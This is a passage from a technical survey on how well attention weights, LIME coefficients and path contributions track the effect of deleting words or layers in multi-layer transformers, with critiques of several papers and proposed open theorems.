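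With flat attention, the approximation would still hold, but the formula would be wrong. A word changes the vector at each of the T_max positions by an amount of order 1/T_max, and [CLS] gives each position a weight of the same order. These indirect effects sum to order 1/T_max over all positions, so a correct formula has to include them. The single-layer proof already lost a term by neglecting many small effects that add up.

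### MLPs and layer normalisation

A full BERT layer, as Suzuki and colleagues describe it, adds the attention output to its input, normalises the sum, adds the output of an MLP and normalises again. Of these steps, only the additions are linear.

Suppose an MLP neuron outputs max(0, x − 1), and two words contribute 1 and 0.5 to x. The neuron outputs 0.5. If we hold the neuron's slope fixed at 1, the first word's contribution is 1. But deleting this word lowers x to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the output falls by only 0.5.

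Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If deleting a word halves the standard deviation, every remaining contribution to the normalised vector doubles, even though the underlying vectors have not changed. The softmax denominator causes the same dilution effect. Holding the normalisation factor fixed hides this effect, just as holding attention fixed hides the effect of "food".

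Completeness at every step does not solve the problem either. Suzuki and colleagues scale their integrated-gradients scores to sum to 1 for the attention part and for the MLP part, so the combined scores also sum to 1. They still claim only approximate agreement with integrated gradients on the whole layer. The whole-layer method multiplies the two parts' gradients at each point along a single path and then averages the products, while the combined method averages each part's gradients over its own path and then multiplies the averages.

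### The six-layer experiment

Lopardo and colleagues trained a deeper classifier, with six layers of six heads, which reached 82.22% accuracy on IMDB. They ran LIME five times on the negative review from their single-layer LIME plot and compared the coefficients with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over the six heads. The Pearson correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 with absolute values.

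They attribute the negative sign to the review's negative classification. They acknowledge that they cannot state the relationship for several layers as they did for one, but conclude that the experiment suggests a significant relationship.

Lopardo and colleagues illustrate this with one review in the appendix and promise broader experiments, so we don't know whether the correlation is typical. Even a correlation of 0.672 leaves 55% of the variance in the sizes of the coefficients unexplained. They also describe the two rankings as closely aligned, but a Pearson correlation does not compare ranks, and a few words with large values can dominate it.

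It is also unclear what the correlation would imply for the theory. The experiment compares LIME with attention weights without using any formula for six layers. In a single layer, LIME's coefficient contains the attention weight as a factor, so their sizes correlate to some degree whatever the token scores are. In six layers, however, the [CLS] vector passes through five more layers after the one the experiment examined.

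The explanation for the sign is easy to test on the 25,000 reviews in the test set. If it is right, the correlation should be positive for reviews that the network classifies as positive. Repeating the comparison for each of the six layers, and with path totals in place of attention weights, would show whether there is any reason to focus on the first layer's weights.

### What is proved for deeper networks

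Most theorems that cover several layers are negative or concern something other than words. Leemann and colleagues extended their result on additive models to networks of any depth, but only those without positional embeddings, as discussed earlier.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski, 2023) studies transformers that process Dyck languages. These consist of strings of brackets that close in the right order, such as "([])", and the bounded version limits how deeply the brackets can nest. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know which opening bracket it must match. Wen and colleagues prove that neither the attention patterns nor individual components have to reflect this nesting structure, even in models that generalise well, including to inputs unlike the training data. According to Lopardo and colleagues, a single layer's attention pattern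 can be "nearly randomized" in an accurate model. A model with attention patterns that look interpretable also may not work the way they suggest.

Lopardo and colleagues cite two similar results on other tasks. A transformer that learns which words belong to the same topic can come close to the best possible loss with uniform attention, because its other parts compensate. On a counting task, the training problem has two distinct solutions, and in one, attention hardly depends on which tokens the text contains.

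These results rule out any theorem stating that, in every accurate transformer, the attention weights of a given layer show which words matter. They do not rule out theorems about path contributions. Even if an attention pattern is nearly random, the network still uses it, and the path expansion with these weights still adds up to the output. It remains open how well the expansion's terms predict the effect of a change in the text.

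For whole layers instead of words, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, derive a relation between removal and gradients. They remove a layer by skipping what it adds, ν, while keeping the residual connection, and measure how much the loss increases. Their theorem gives this increase as a gradient term plus a remainder that is quadratic in the length of ν. The gradient term is the inner product of the loss gradient at the last layer with

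(I + J_L) ··· (I + J_{l+1}) ν,

where J_j is the matrix of derivatives of block j. These derivatives include all the query, key and value terms written out above, as well as the MLPs and normalisation. (Since removal subtracts ν, the term needs a minus sign, which the printed formula lacks.) The proof assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and that the matrices J_j are bounded.

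A quadratic remainder is small only if the layer adds little, so the theorem is least informative about the layers that matter most. Abbes and colleagues report that removing the first layer of their transformers accounts for about 62% of the total increase in loss over all layers. They also find that ranking layers by the effect of removing them and ranking them by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights gives an average rank correlation of only 0.47 across transformers.

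Their explicit bound on disagreement concerns a different pair of measures. It compares the loss increase from removing a layer with how much the layer changes under LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. In transformers of up to 14 billion parameters, removing early layers did the most damage, while fine-tuning mostly changed the late ones. To explain this, they assume four things:

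- Each block's derivative matrix has a norm of at most β.
- The first layer adds a vector at least κ times as long as any other layer does.
- More than half of the gradient that LoRA can use, adjusted for curvature, lies in the later half of the network.
- The first layer's direct effect on the output does not cancel out on average.

With L layers, the early half's share of the total loss increase is then at least κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L). For 28 layers, this guarantees the early half a majority only if κ exceeds about 400 when β = 0.1, or about 7.5 billion when β = 1. According to the appendix, the assumption about κ keeps the bound from vanishing as networks get deeper, but the bound goes to zero for any fixed κ. The proof also has a gap, because the assumption about cancellation restricts only the first layer's direct effect, and that layer's indirect effect through later layers can be larger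 and have the opposite sign.

### Later layers that compensate

Removal and path contributions can also differ for a reason that doesn't arise in a single layer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) discusses the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model partly compensate for the removal of an attention layer. A removal score includes this compensation, so it can be far lower than a score from a method that doesn't let the other layers react.

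Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) saw a similar pattern in a 12-layer DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injections, which are attempts to manipulate a language model through its input. They write the final vector as the sum of the embedding and everything the attention and MLP blocks add, and note that this ignores normalisation. They score each head by its direct contribution to the output, weighted by how much the head and its layer add to the running vector. Removing the top six heads lowered the F1 score by 0.014 when they chose the heads from correctly detected attacks, and by 0.009 when they used correctly accepted prompts. When they ranked heads by direct contribution alone, the drops were 0.009 and 0.015 respectively.

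They suspect that the remaining heads compensate, perhaps because the network is larger than the task requires. The published table has no row for six random heads, so it is hard to say how much of even this small drop comes from the choice of heads.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), the companion to the *Conditional Collapse* paper, tries to account for such interactions exactly. It gives an exact formula for how the effects of removed parts combine when they all belong to the same block. For parts in several blocks, it adds up the blocks' interactions, correcting each for what later blocks do to it. A block's correction is zero if, for example, the only part removed from it is its MLP. In general, computing the correction requires following the change through every later block, which the paper describes as the question *Conditional Collapse* left open. The paper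 also measures the correction in a pretrained model.

### Open problems

A useful theorem would bound the difference between a word's path total and the effect of deleting it. For one head, this difference is exactly α_j |f₋ⱼ|, the word's weight times the size of the output without it. For "food" in the original example, it is 0.3 × 4/7, or about 0.17.

For a stack of L attention layers without MLPs or normalisation, one can prove a crude version by replacing the old attention weights with the new ones one layer at a time. Let η_k be the largest total change in any position's weights in layer k when the word is masked, m_k the largest factor by which M_k can stretch a vector, and R the length of the longest embedding. Then

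|path total − removal effect| ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ R Σ_k η_k m_k Π_{l≠k} (1 + m_l).

In the two-layer example, masking "food" changes each position's weights by a total of 0.6 in each layer, so the bound is 3 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 2) = 7.2, while the actual difference is 0.47. With twelve layers and every m_k equal to 1, the product alone contributes a factor of 2,048. The bound of Abbes and colleagues has the same kind of exponential growth.

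The bound also requires the attention weights after the deletion, but computing them means running the network on the shortened text, which already gives the removal effect. The open problem is therefore to find a bound that uses only quantities from one run on the full text and does not grow exponentially with depth for trained networks. This is easy in the first layer, where η₁ is twice the largest weight that any remaining position gives to the deleted word. In later layers, one must also bound the change in the attention logits. If no logit changes by more than ε, each weight changes by at most a factor of e^(2ε), but ε is harder to bound because each logit is a product of two vectors that both change. The Hydra effect implies that no such bound can be small for every word and every network. Cui and Fan's analysis of gradient-weighted attention maps, among the most recent, explicitly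 leaves out how the maps change with the input.

For LIME, a multi-layer theorem seems within reach if attention is flat, meaning that every attention weight in every layer lies between c/T_max and C/T_max. The theorem would also assume that a review has T = T_max^ε distinct tokens with ε < 1, and that the MLPs and normalisation steps are smooth with bounded derivatives. It would then state that a word's coefficient equals the change in the network's output when that word alone is restored in a text made up entirely of [UNK] tokens, up to an error of order T_max^(ε−2). The error should be this small because two words can interact only through a product of two weights, which is of order T_max^(−2), and each word has fewer than T partners. The theorem would describe networks in which no word gets much attention, so we would learn little from it about trained ones.

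A more realistic version would allow up to k dominant words to hold any share of the attention, while all other weights stay below C/T_max. One could then treat each of the 2^k combinations of surviving dominant words separately and use the ratio of averages within each. Nobody appears to have worked out the resulting coefficients or their error, even for a single layer.

A surrogate with two numbers per word reproduces a single head exactly on every reduced text. With two attention layers, the output on a reduced text also depends on how strongly each word attends to each other word in the first layer, and on how pairs of words combine in the second layer's logits. The SLALOM surrogate of Leemann and colleagues keeps only the two numbers, yet it predicted the effects of deletions in trained transformers better than additive scores did. A theorem would have to bound SLALOM's worst error over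 all reduced texts in terms of how much the second layer's query and keys vary with the text.
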